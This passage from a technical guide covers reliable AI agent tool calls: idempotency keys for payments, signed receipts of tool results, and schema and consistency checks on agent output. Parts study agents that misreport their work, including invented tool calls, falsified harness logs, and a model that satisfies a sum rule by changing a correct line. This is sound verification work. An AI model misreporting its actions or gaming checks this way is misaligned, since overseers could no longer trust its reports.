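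A rule that rejects every write without a key would therefore address about 95% of these duplicates. Rejecting the write is safe because the request hasn't left the executor yet. When agents did send a key the first time, they reused it in 432 of 434 repeats. If they had reused keys at the same rate in the other 56 repeats, only two or three duplicates would have remained. That estimate may be optimistic, because an agent that omits the key once may also be less reliable about reusing it later.

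The rule would not have stopped the last two cases, in which the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1` to the old one. A request with a new key satisfies the rule and charges the card again. Li recommends that the harness assign a single key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies. The executor then doesn't need a key from the model, and the rejection rule serves as a backup for tools that a developer forgot to set up.

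### What the key should be made from

If the executor makes the key, it has to decide whether a call is a retry or a new action. It can mistakenly give a retry a new key, so that the customer pays twice, or reuse an old key for a new charge, so that the second charge never happens.

To see the second problem, suppose the customer's card has a $100.00 limit per payment, so the customer asks to pay invoice 4417 in two charges of $60.00. If both charges get the same key, the service responds to the second request by returning the saved response from the first. That response reports success, so the agent may tell the customer that the full $120.00 was paid when the company has received only $60.00.

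| Source of the key | Merges two intended charges if | Splits one intended charge if |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It reuses the key for the second payment | It writes a new key for a retry |
| Hash of the arguments | Both payments have the same arguments | Any argument changes between attempts |
| Hash with an hourly time bucket | Identical payments fall within the same hour | The attempts fall in different hours |
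| Position in a workflow | One position stands for both payments | The harness gives the retry a new position |
| Stored record of each intended payment | The record lists them as one payment | Someone enters the payment twice |

A hash of the call's arguments is the easiest key to build. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark on how agents recover from failures, computes keys from the task, the tool's name and its arguments. It states its assumption that identical calls within a task are one intended action, which fails for the two $60.00 payments. Oracle's *Idempotency*, part of the documentation for its agent framework locus, describes a similar hash that works inside the harness. The first call executes, and later calls with the same arguments in the same run return its cached result.

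Locus also caches exceptions, which is risky for payments. If a charge times out after the service has executed it, Locus caches the error and returns it whenever the model repeats the same call, without charging the card again. But Oracle explains that the model must change an argument to try again. A model that edits the description from "Invoice 4417" to "Payment for invoice 4417" would get past the cache and charge the card a second time.

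*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) reduces that problem by having each tool declare which fields go into the key. Its business system requires a key for every tool that writes data, and it returns the cached result for repeats within 24 hours. For a charge, the fields could include the invoice and amount but leave out the description. A key based only on the customer would merge payments for different invoices, and a key that includes the amount would still merge the two $60.00 payments.

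Including the time in the key does not reliably distinguish a retry from a new action. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues hash the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a time bucket. With hourly buckets, an attempt at 11:59:58 and its retry five seconds later get different keys, while two identical payments intended for 12:05 and 12:20 get the same key. If attempts start at random times, a retry after s seconds crosses a bucket boundary with probability s/B, where B is the bucket's length in seconds and s is smaller than B. For a retry after 90 seconds with hourly buckets, that is 90/3600, or 2.5%. Daily buckets would reduce this to about 0.1% but would give identical payments made on the same day the same key.

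The printed algorithm passes the same key to both of the wrapper's own attempts, so the boundary can't separate them. The boundary matters when the model repeats the call itself, or when the program restarts and recomputes the key.

A call's position in a program is a better guide to its purpose. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) studies workflows whose code a model writes and later repairs. Its system identifies each call by its place in the code, its place among parallel calls, and how many times the workflow has reached it, so two $60.00 payments from the same line of code have different occurrence counts. Across 22 repairs, the system reused the results of 258 completed calls without a duplicate. In a live test with six parallel calls, it made seven paid calls instead of twelve. A separate check stops the workflow if the contents of a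 completed call have changed.

An ordinary agent loop has no such program. Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, point out that an agent decides on its writes as it runs, so the code has no fixed place for a developer to attach a key. Numbering the calls doesn't solve this, because a retry gets a new number. Tool call identifiers have the same flaw, since a retry of `call_02` might be `call_03`. Shaikh and colleagues found a version of this mistake in their own platform, where an identifier included the transaction number. Identical content from two transactions got two identifiers, so the platform couldn't use them to recognise repeats.

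### One key for each intended payment

For invoice 4417, the best source of the key is a record of what the company intends to charge. The billing system creates one row for "invoice 4417, payment 1". If the customer splits the payment, it creates a second row. The executor looks up the row before every attempt:

```
record = find or create(invoice 4417, payment 1,
                        new random key, arguments)

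if the arguments differ from the record:  refuse
if the record holds a final result:       return it as a repeat
otherwise:                                send with the record's key
```

The executor must store the record before it sends the request. Otherwise a crash just after sending would lose the key, and the restarted program would create another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this order so that a replacement worker can read the unfinished record and retry with the same key. The executor must also find or create the record in one indivisible step, or two workers could simultaneously create different keys for the same action. A uniqueness rule in the database prevents this. Shaikh and colleagues use one to stop two workers from starting the same recovery action.

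The key can be random, because the record links it to the payment. Jena and colleagues recommend random keys because an attacker who guesses another client's key might be able to retrieve that client's saved response. A model tends to write keys that are readable and therefore easier to guess, such as `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon` in one of Li's runs.

Leaving the amount out of the key also helps catch retries that change the amount. If the model retries with $1,200.00, the key stays the same and the service rejects the request, whereas including the amount would produce a new key and let the request through. The executor should refuse the changed request before sending it, since the first charge may already exist. When an amount does need correcting, Stripe advises clients to establish that the original request neither succeeded nor is still running before they use a new key.

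The harness also needs to tell the model when a result comes from an earlier call. Otherwise the model may mistake a suppressed repeat for a new payment and report two charges. Stripe adds the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true` to replayed responses, which the harness can turn into a statement that the charge had already gone through and no new one was made. Shaikh and colleagues recommend a separate verdict for suppressed duplicates. In their platform, a correctly blocked repeat led to the same fatal result as a stuck agent or one that had used up its budget.

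This works well when the company already records what it owes and expects to receive. The receipt email can have a row too, linked to the charge. For less structured actions, such as writing notes to customers, nobody has listed the intended messages in advance. The executor can then treat an identical call in the same run as a retry unless the model explicitly marks the message as new. The model can get that wrong, but a missing or repeated note usually does much less damage than a repeated charge.

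### Preventing a duplicate does not settle the outcome

A harness can prevent every duplicate action and still be unable to determine whether a customer has paid. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by replaying 96 recorded model responses from 24 cases through different versions of an executor. The tests included killing the program at chosen moments, while a separate record at the target showed what had happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

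The full version repeated no action in 200 known trials on each platform, which covered crashes after the action and replayed requests. Each of three simpler versions repeated an action in 117 of 200. Xu then kept the keys and the executor's ledger but turned off reconciliation, the step that queries the target after a crash to find out what happened. This version still repeated no action, but in all 100 known cases where the program crashed after the action, the executor couldn't determine whether the action had taken place.

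That result depends partly on how the executor treats an unfinished action. Xu's executor reports it as ambiguous instead of resending the request. If the service returns the saved response, resending the request with the same key would often resolve the ambiguity, as Li's second proposition implies. Reconciliation is still necessary when the key has expired, when the saved response is a server error, or when the company doesn't want to risk starting a charge it no longer needs.

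The full version handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On Windows, it added about 91 milliseconds to the median action, which hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply, but it added more than a second to the slowest actions. Strict record-keeping caused a more serious problem. When Xu made the executor's writes to its evidence log fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved because the executor doesn't mark an action as finished without the evidence. That is probably the right choice for a charge, but somebody has to work through the unresolved cases.

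### When the service accepts no keys

Many services don't accept keys, so the executor needs other ways to reduce the risk. The best is to use a write that is harmless to repeat. One of Xu's operations changed a case's state only if the case was still in the expected earlier state. After a lost or delayed response, the simpler versions sent this change again without a key, but the second request failed its condition every time. The same versions duplicated every alert and ticket update. An update such as "mark invoice 4417 as paid if it is unpaid" can work this way, but a card charge usually can't.

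If the service documents a short limit on processing time, the executor can wait until the limit and the read lag have both passed and then check once. A unique reference in the write makes that check more reliable. For example, the subject line of the receipt could contain "4417-1", so that a search doesn't find an older email about the same invoice. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe the exposure that remains without keys as a small window. Given Li's late commits, the window is probably small only when the service finishes quickly.

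Without a known limit, the executor should hold the write and ask a person. For this reason, *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud services and devices, does not automatically repeat uncertain actions. The executor also has to turn off any automatic retries in the software library that sends the request. It should then block the model from repeating the call through any tool.

The harness's message to the model at this point can make duplicates more likely. With Li's guard, models were told that it would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator in 12% of late-commit episodes without the guard but only 3% with it. Its late-commit duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard's check couldn't detect the delayed request either. A better message would be that the outcome is unknown and that the executor will not send the charge again until a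 person has resolved it.

None of this prevents redelivery. Li tested an ideal policy that could see every request still in progress, which no real harness can do. It reached 87% exactly-once success with the original services, and 95% of its remaining duplicates came from redelivered writes without keys. For those writes, the executor can only check for a second effect afterwards and have someone undo it, which is possible for a charge but not for an email. This gives companies a good reason to make payments through a service that supports keys.

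## Keeping a record of tool results that the agent cannot alter

Checks on an agent's answer have to compare it with what the tools returned. The conversation in the model's context is a poor source for this, because the harness may have shortened it and the model wrote much of it. Receipts are a better source. A receipt is a record of one tool call and its result that the harness makes and the agent cannot change.

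### What goes into a receipt

The harness should write one receipt for every call, including calls that fail or that the executor refuses. It should include the arguments that reached the tool. These can differ from the ones the model wrote, because the executor may have replaced an idempotency key or filled in an amount. In Gurram's experiment with altered arguments, a log of the model's text would have shown the right city next to a result for the wrong one.

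For the invoice charge, a receipt could look like this:

| Field | Value | Why a later check needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and position | Run 830, entry 2 | An old receipt can't support a claim about today's run |
| Call identifier | `call_02` | It links the result to the model's request |
| Tool and server | `charge_customer`, live payments server | Two servers can offer tools with the same name |
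| Arguments as executed | Invoice 4417, customer C-2081, 120.00, USD | The model may have asked for something else |
| Idempotency key | The stored key for payment 1 | A replayed response isn't a second charge |
| Outcome | Succeeded | A refused or failed call can't support "I charged" |
| Result hash | Fingerprint of the full response | It shows whether the stored response has changed |
| Start and end time | 10:20:03 to 10:20:04 UTC | The charge must come after the approval |
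| Previous entry | Fingerprint of receipt 1 | It shows whether someone removed or reordered receipts |
| Signature | Computed over all the fields above | It shows whether someone changed a field |

The harness also has to keep the response itself. A check could use the fingerprint to confirm that a copy of the response is genuine, but couldn't recover the amount from the fingerprint alone.

The outcome field needs more than two values. Maxwell's (2026) *Epistemic Guard* describes a recorder that logs a call as "executed" but not successful if the tool server crashes during it. This is safe for judging the agent's answer, since a crashed call shouldn't support a claim of success. But a program deciding whether to retry a payment might conclude that no charge took place. Wang's (2026) *Correctover Conformance Shape (CCS)* proposes a format with a separate "unknown" status for interrupted calls,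 which suits payments better.

Finally, the agent must not be able to reach the receipts with any of its tools, including a command line. Maxwell's recorder runs as a separate process between the agent and its tool servers, and it removes the signing key from the settings it passes to those servers. If untrusted code runs on the same machine, the recorder also needs its own user account so that the code can't read the key file. The recorder logs only the traffic that passes through it, so a payment request sent from an unmonitored command line gets no receipt.

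### Hashes and keyed signatures

The fingerprint in the table is a hash. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and the usual choice, SHA-256, gives 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody has published a practical method for finding two texts with the same hash. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) gives the hash of the word hello, which begins 2cf24dba. With quotation marks around the word, the hash begins 5aa762ae. Because such small differences change the hash, the harness has to put the fields into a standard form before hashing them, as the executor does for approvals.

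A hash doesn't hide a value that someone can guess. An outsider who knew everything about the charge except the amount could hash all 100,000 amounts up to $1,000.00 and see which one matches.

A plain hash doesn't stop forgery either. Someone who changes $120.00 to $1,200.00 in the stored response can compute a new hash and replace the old one. To prevent this, the harness can use a keyed signature such as an HMAC, which mixes a secret key K into the hash of the message m:

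```
tag = H( (K xor opad) + H( (K xor ipad) + m ) )
```

H is the hash function, the plus sign joins two strings, and opad and ipad are fixed constants that turn K into two different keys. To check a receipt, the harness recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. Without K, nobody can compute the right tag for an altered receipt. The formula hashes twice because, if the tag were a single SHA-256 hash of the key followed by the message, an attacker with one valid tag could append text to the message and compute a valid tag for the longer version.

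The same key creates and checks an HMAC, so an auditor who can verify receipts could also forge them. Public-key signatures such as Ed25519 avoid this by using a private key to sign and a public key to verify.

### When a signature adds something

If the harness keeps its receipts in a database that the agent can't reach, and checks the answer itself a second later, signing the receipts adds almost nothing, because a database lookup would reveal an invented call anyway. A signature becomes useful when the record leaves the harness's control, for instance when it goes to another company or passes through software that could change it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google already sign blocks of their models' reasoning, which the developer's software sends back with the next request. The signature lets each company recognise its own model's text. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the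 request if a required signature is missing.

A signature can't stop the party that signs a record from falsifying it. Dai and colleagues made a coding harness called aider falsify its own log, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in another 14. The harness had sealed its log with a hash chain, and the chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, and the other thirteen had no append-only log.

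A hash chain links each entry to the one before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, the rule is:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n-1), n, fields(n) )
```

If someone edits receipt 2, its contents no longer match its hash, and recomputing that hash breaks the link to receipt 3. But a person with full control of the database can recompute the whole chain or delete the newest entries. The operator therefore has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place where nobody can overwrite it, such as locked cloud storage.

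Even a perfect chain covers only the events that someone recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao proves that this limit applies to any log written only by the party under audit. Suppose the claim that a manager approved every charge is true. The log, its signatures and any outside copies of its hashes would be the same if there had also been an unapproved charge that the log left out. A rule that uses only those records must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and if that verdict is "supported", it is wrong in the second case.

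The remedy is a second record kept by another party, such as the one the payment service already keeps for invoice 4417. The harness can compare the two records and look for any charge without a receipt or receipt without a charge.

Dai and colleagues tested this approach with a ledger outside the harness that recorded model traffic, processes and file changes. It exposed all 28 falsified logs. In a later test on 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms. Without the ledger, Claude Sonnet 5 detected only 49% of the alterations in an earlier set of records.

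### Basu's receipt system

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, an agent runtime that executes each tool call and signs a receipt for it with an HMAC. The runtime gives the model the raw output and the receipt's identifier but not the key. The model is prompted to label each claim in its answer with the receipt behind it and the claim's category, such as direct tool output, an inference or a report that nothing was found. The categories come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge.

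Ordinary code then looks up each receipt, checks its signature, and compares the claimed counts and facts with the receipt's fields. A claim that a search found nothing passes only if the receipt shows zero results.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an injected error, with 200 answers for each of six types:

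| Injected error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The method detected 91% of the errors, with false alarms on 4% of the correct answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences detected 45% of the errors, with 12% false alarms and a delay of three to five seconds. A small trained classifier detected 68%, with 10% false alarms.

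### How far the results hold up

NabaOS's reported detection rates are inconsistent. Its rates for the six error types average about 87%, but its rates for the four languages average 90.8%, which matches the headline rate. Both averages should equal the overall rate for the same 1,200 answers, because the error types are equally large and so are the languages. They differ by more than 40 answers, so at least one set of rates must be wrong. A simple pattern-matching method in the same comparison has a similar discrepancy, with a headline rate of 35% and an average of 24.5% across error types. NabaOS leads by a wide margin whichever figures are right, so the ranking probably holds even though the exact rates are unreliable.

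The errors were synthetic, and real agents also make errors that nobody thought to inject. To create an invented tool call, Basu inserted a reference to an identifier that didn't exist. An exact lookup should catch every such reference, so the missed 5.8% must come from another step, perhaps finding the claims in the text.

Maxwell's results suggest that false alarms could be much more common in practice. Maxwell tested a different receipt checker on 60 answers that models wrote after calls to running tool servers, some of which failed or crashed. The checker caught 25 of 26 unsupported answers but also flagged 13 of 34 accurate ones, a false-alarm rate of 38%, compared with 10% on 250 prepared answers. Seven of the 13 false alarms were honest reports that the agent had tried something and failed. The receipts did help considerably, since without them the checker flagged 24 of the 34 accurate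 answers and caught no more of the unsupported ones. Even Basu's 4% false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than real detections if the agent rarely misreports its work.

Basu's benchmark also doesn't test the signature, because all the injected errors are in the agent's answer and none involves a forged or altered receipt. An unsigned table in the runtime's own database would presumably have given the same detection rates.

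The printed signature has a gap as well. It covers these fields:

```
id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms
```

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula includes neither the count nor the facts that the runtime extracts from the output. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count from three to five, and the signature would still verify. The formula does include the hash of the output, so a checker can confirm that the stored output matches its hash and then recompute the count and facts from it. Signing every field would also expose such changes, but recomputing also catches mistakes in the original extraction.

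Part of the method relies on labels that the agent writes itself, so that part of the check isn't external. About 92% of Claude's answers included the requested labels, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open-weight models. The system treats an answer without labels as unsupported. If a model labels an inference as direct tool output, the system can only make a rough comparison with the receipt. The tests for invented calls and wrong counts can work without the labels.

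### What a receipt proves

If the harness is trustworthy and its key is safe, a valid receipt for the charge proves that the harness sent this call with these arguments and received this response, but not that the response was true. Maxwell points out that a malicious tool server can return a false success and still get a validly signed receipt. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims marked "Fully Verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool's output contained an error.

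A receipt also doesn't prove that the agent's reasoning is correct. The agent could cite a genuine receipt for $120.00 and wrongly conclude that the customer has no other unpaid invoices.

A second signature helps only if it comes from an independent party. The format xkumakichi proposes lets the party that delegated a task sign the receipt along with the agent that did it. As xkumakichi acknowledges, two signatures controlled by one operator don't amount to two observers, and two parties can agree to sign a false record.

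### Why zero-knowledge proofs answer a different question

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input, without revealing the model's weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. The provider then expresses the model's calculation as a large set of equations and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all. The customer can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds without running the model.

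Such a proof is useful to a customer who suspects that a company is serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A signed receipt from the company wouldn't settle the matter because it comes from the party under suspicion, as Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next*. But the proof doesn't help with the invoice. If the agent wrote "I charged $120.00" without ever calling the payment tool, the proof would still be valid, because the model did generate that sentence. Song explicitly states that the system doesn't prove that external tool outputs are true.

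Basu also objects that these proofs take minutes per query. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by the model Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to verify it. However, the time required is falling. Xia and colleagues list a system called Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second with the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4.

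Song's system reduces the work by checking random samples of the calculation, though its default settings allow a provider to skip just under half of it. The objection that proofs take too much computation may therefore not last, but more efficient proofs still wouldn't show that a charge took place. A company that needs both assurances could use a proof for the model and receipts for its tools.

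### Proposed formats

In 2026 several people submitted receipt formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as Internet-Drafts, including the formats by xkumakichi and Wang. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) covers decisions about access. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) covers verdicts on factual claims that an agent is about to act on. It requires a verifier to distinguish a finding about the claim from a failure of its own software, such as a timeout.

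These are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed, so none is a standard. Each expires within six months unless its author renews it. Farley's expires on 30 December 2026 and xkumakichi's on 3 January 2027. A company that checks only its own agents can choose any format, but one that exchanges receipts with others should expect the details to change.

An IETF working group has also adopted AIMS, a broader draft on agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao points out that the minimum fields for these records include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A record could meet that minimum by showing that the agent charged a customer but not how much.

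## Checking the form and logic of the output

Receipts are only useful for checking an answer if code can find the individual statements in it. Code can't reliably take apart a sentence such as "I charged $120.00 for invoice 4417 and emailed the receipt", so many harnesses ask the model to finish with a record of named fields that follows an output schema. For the invoice agent, the record might be:

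```json
{"invoice": 4417,
 "lines": ["40.00", "55.00", "25.00"],
 "total": "120.00",
 "charge_id": "ch_881",
 "charged_at": "2026-12-04T10:20:04Z",
 "receipt_sent_at": "2026-12-04T10:20:09Z",
 "status": "charged"}
```

The harness can first check that the record has the right form, then that its parts agree with each other.

### Two ways to enforce a schema

The older method is to let the model write freely and then validate the result. If the record breaks the schema, the harness sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. This works with any model and any rule that code can test, but each retry takes another model call and may also fail. In one experiment on small models, described below, 61.5% of attempts were valid. At that rate, if attempts fail independently, 5.7% of tasks would still have no valid record after three attempts. The real figure would probably be higher,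 because a model that gets a schema wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

The other way is constrained decoding, which prevents the error during generation. A model writes one token at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Before each choice, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid record, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula that amounts to this:

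```
new P(token) = P(token) / Z   if the schema allows the token
               0              otherwise

Z = total probability of all allowed tokens
```

Suppose a schema has two required fields. The status must be "charged" or "failed", and the total must be an amount with two decimals. The probabilities below are invented, and the table treats each word or amount as a single token:

| Position | What the model would write | What the schema allows | After masking |
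|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Here" 50%, `{` 40%, "I" 10% | `{` | `{` 100% |
| First field name | `status` 90%, `result` 10% | `status` | `status` 100% |
| Value of the status | "pending" 70%, "charged" 20%, "failed" 10% | "charged", "failed" | "charged" 67%, "failed" 33% |
| Second field name | `total` 80%, `amount` 20% | `total` | `total` 100% |
| Value of the total | "120.00" 75%, "102.00" 15%, "about 120" 10% | Any amount with two decimals | "120.00" 83%, "102.00" 17% |
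| End | `}` 60%, a comma 40% | `}` | `}` 100% |

The mask removes the chatty opening, the misnamed fields and "about 120". It also makes the wrong total, $102.00, slightly more likely, because it has the right form.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer if the schema allows that answer. At each step, masking divides the answer's probability by the total probability of the tokens the schema allows, which is never more than 1. For example, if the card has been charged, the probability of the correct status rises from 20% to 67%. But if the payment is still pending, the schema doesn't allow the correct status, so the probability of that status falls from 70% to zero. The proof also assumes that the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning stay the same.

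### What the main providers guarantee

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* both promise records that match the developer's schema, but each supports only part of the JSON Schema language:

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | At most 24 per request | None, but a field may allow null |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Rejected | Supported |
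| Minimum and maximum length of a list | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Supported |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Rejected | Supported |
| Size limits | 16 fields with more than one type, plus limits on the compiled schema | 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting |

Both return an error when a schema uses an unsupported feature. Google's Gemini silently ignores such features instead, according to a February 2026 check by the software company dottxt. That is riskier, because a developer who sets a maximum charge of $500.00 may wrongly believe the limit is in force.

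The guarantees also have exceptions. If the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit, the output may not match the schema, so the harness should check why generation stopped before reading the record. Anthropic's models may also change the capitalisation of a value from a fixed list, so code that compares such values should ignore case.

Developers can combine the two methods. Anthropic provides helper software that removes unsupported limits from the schema and adds them to the field descriptions, where the model can read them. Some of these helpers then validate the response against the original schema. A second validation takes very little computation and catches responses that violate a limit the provider ignored.

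### Valid records with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested how often valid records are also correct. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the resulting record with a reference answer. The texts were encyclopedia passages, documents converted from images, and meeting transcripts.

All 21 models produced valid records more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. On the encyclopedia passages, GPT-5.4 followed the schema almost every time, yet only 48.6% of its records were entirely correct. On the meeting transcripts, the best model got 23.7% of the values right. In one transcript, the speakers said the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35", an error no schema check would catch.

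The strict scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the reference answer is "American", and gives no credit for correct list items in a different order. Singh and colleagues also turned reasoning off where they could, so current models with reasoning would probably score higher.

They repeated the test with the provider enforcing the schema, using three models and the 115 meeting transcripts:

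| Model | Valid, schema in prompt only | Valid, schema enforced | Values right, schema in prompt only | Values right, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

An invalid record scores zero on all its values, so these accuracy figures partly measure validity. Dividing accuracy by validity gives a rough accuracy for the valid records alone, which for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 27.6% without enforcement and 28.2% with it. The other two models also change by less than one point. With enforcement, the two Gemini models produced more valid records, but the values in those records were wrong about as often as before.

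### Large schemas

Enforcement can also fail if the schema is too large. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on filling in five schemas, with 12 to 369 fields each, from 35 PDF documents. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts produced a valid record. All 42 attempts at the 369-field schema, which covered company financial reports, failed. A complete record for it takes about 24,000 tokens.

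When Ferguson and colleagues switched on the providers' enforcement, the number of valid records fell by 30 to 77. Most of the drop occurred because all three providers rejected the schema for résumés, which had produced 26 valid records in the first test. Where the providers accepted a schema, the results varied. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, while GPT-5's share on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%.

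In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 93,695 real requests to extract data from web pages. The share of valid records fell from 98% to 20% when schemas had seven or more levels of nesting, and to about 65% when they had 200 or more keys. GPT-4o-mini handled 87% of the requests, and the models in *ExtractBench* are about a year old, so current models may cope with larger schemas. The invoice record is far smaller than these schemas. A developer who needs hundreds of fields can ask for several small records and combine them in code.

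### Can constraints make answers worse?

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that enforcing a schema can make small models less accurate. In the main test, three models with under 2 billion parameters answered simple problems that tested arithmetic, logic and similar skills. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

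The loss was smaller for software that can use only valid records, because without enforcement many correct answers came in broken JSON. The share of outputs that were both usable and correct fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. The bigger problem is that valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The harness can detect a broken record and try again, but a format check doesn't catch a wrong answer in valid JSON.

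In Ray's most striking result, from a calendar task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of correct records fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it, even though every record was valid in both cases. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking alone is unlikely to have caused this. All 200 records were valid without enforcement, so a mask that allowed everything the schema allows would have had almost nothing to remove. Something else probably differed. For example, the prompts may have been different, or the decoder may have been stricter than the schema about spacing or field order. Another of Ray's models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement, and its accuracy also depended on which software ran it. Developers should therefore test the combination of model, schema and software they plan to use.

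*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. In six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for masking. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy from the request, but one of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when the provider enforced formats other than JSON.

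Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained output using the same prompt and expected format. Across open models of various sizes, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The most reliable gains came from constraints that revealed something about the answer. For example, one task was to join the last letters of four words, and the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. A constraint on the format of an invoice total gives no comparable clue, so the gain would probably be smaller.

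These results are compatible if most of the harm comes from making a model reason inside a rigid format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gain when the model writes an unconstrained draft before the constrained answer. On school mathematics problems, the share of a 1-billion-parameter model's answers that were both valid and correct rose from 15.24% to 39.0%.

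This suits agents well, because an agent has usually finished its reasoning and tool calls before it writes the final record. Anthropic's constraints don't apply to the model's thinking, so the model can still reason freely first. Enforcing a small schema is therefore likely to do little harm with a capable current model, provided the schema allows every answer that could be true.

### Rules that a schema does not express

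Suppose the agent gets two digits of the total the wrong way round:

```json
{"lines": ["40.00", "55.00", "25.00"], "total": "102.00"}
```

Every amount is text with two decimals, so the record passes the schema. But the lines ($40.00, $55.00 and $25.00) add up to $120.00, and the stated total is $102.00. JSON Schema can't add fields together, so the harness needs a separate rule in code, which should do the sum in whole cents to avoid rounding errors.

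The full record needs at least four such rules:

| Rule | Test for the invoice record | An error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sums agree | The lines add up to the total | $102.00 for $120.00 |
| Dates are in order | The charge comes before the receipt, and neither is in the future | A receipt dated before the charge |
| Identifiers exist | The invoice and charge numbers are in the company's records and belong together | A made-up charge number |
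| A status has its evidence | "charged" requires a charge number and a time | "charged" with no charge number |

The rules have to match how the company does business. If the customer gets a $10.00 discount, the lines no longer add up to the total, and the sum rule rejects a correct record unless the schema has a field for discounts. The date rule has to convert both times to the same time zone. It also assumes that the company never sends a receipt before charging the card.

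A schema can express part of the last rule by offering two versions of the record, one for "charged" with a required charge number and one for "failed" without it. A constrained decoder can't then produce a "charged" record that lacks a charge number. But once the model has started the "charged" version, it has to write a number even if it doesn't have one, so the rule is useful only together with the lookup, which tests whether the number exists.

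The order of the fields may matter too. OpenAI's models write them in the order the schema gives, while Anthropic's write all required fields before any optional ones. If the status comes first, the model writes "charged" before it has to produce the charge number. Putting the charge number and the times first, as in the record above, lets the model base the status on whether it has that evidence.

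### A record can be consistent and false

The following record passes the schema and all four rules:

```json
{"invoice": 4417,
 "lines": ["40.00", "55.00", "7.00"],
 "total": "102.00",
 "charge_id": "ch_881",
 "charged_at": "2026-12-04T10:20:04Z",
 "receipt_sent_at": "2026-12-04T10:20:09Z",
 "status": "charged"}
```

The lines add up, the dates are in order, and the charge number is real and belongs to invoice 4417. But the third line should be $25.00, and the customer paid $120.00. Only a comparison with the stored invoice or the tool results would show the mistake.

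Asking the model to try again can produce this kind of record. If the harness rejects the $102.00 total with the message "the lines must add up to the total", the model can satisfy the rule by correcting the total or by changing the $25.00 line to $7.00. The second change lets the record pass and removes the inconsistency that revealed the error.

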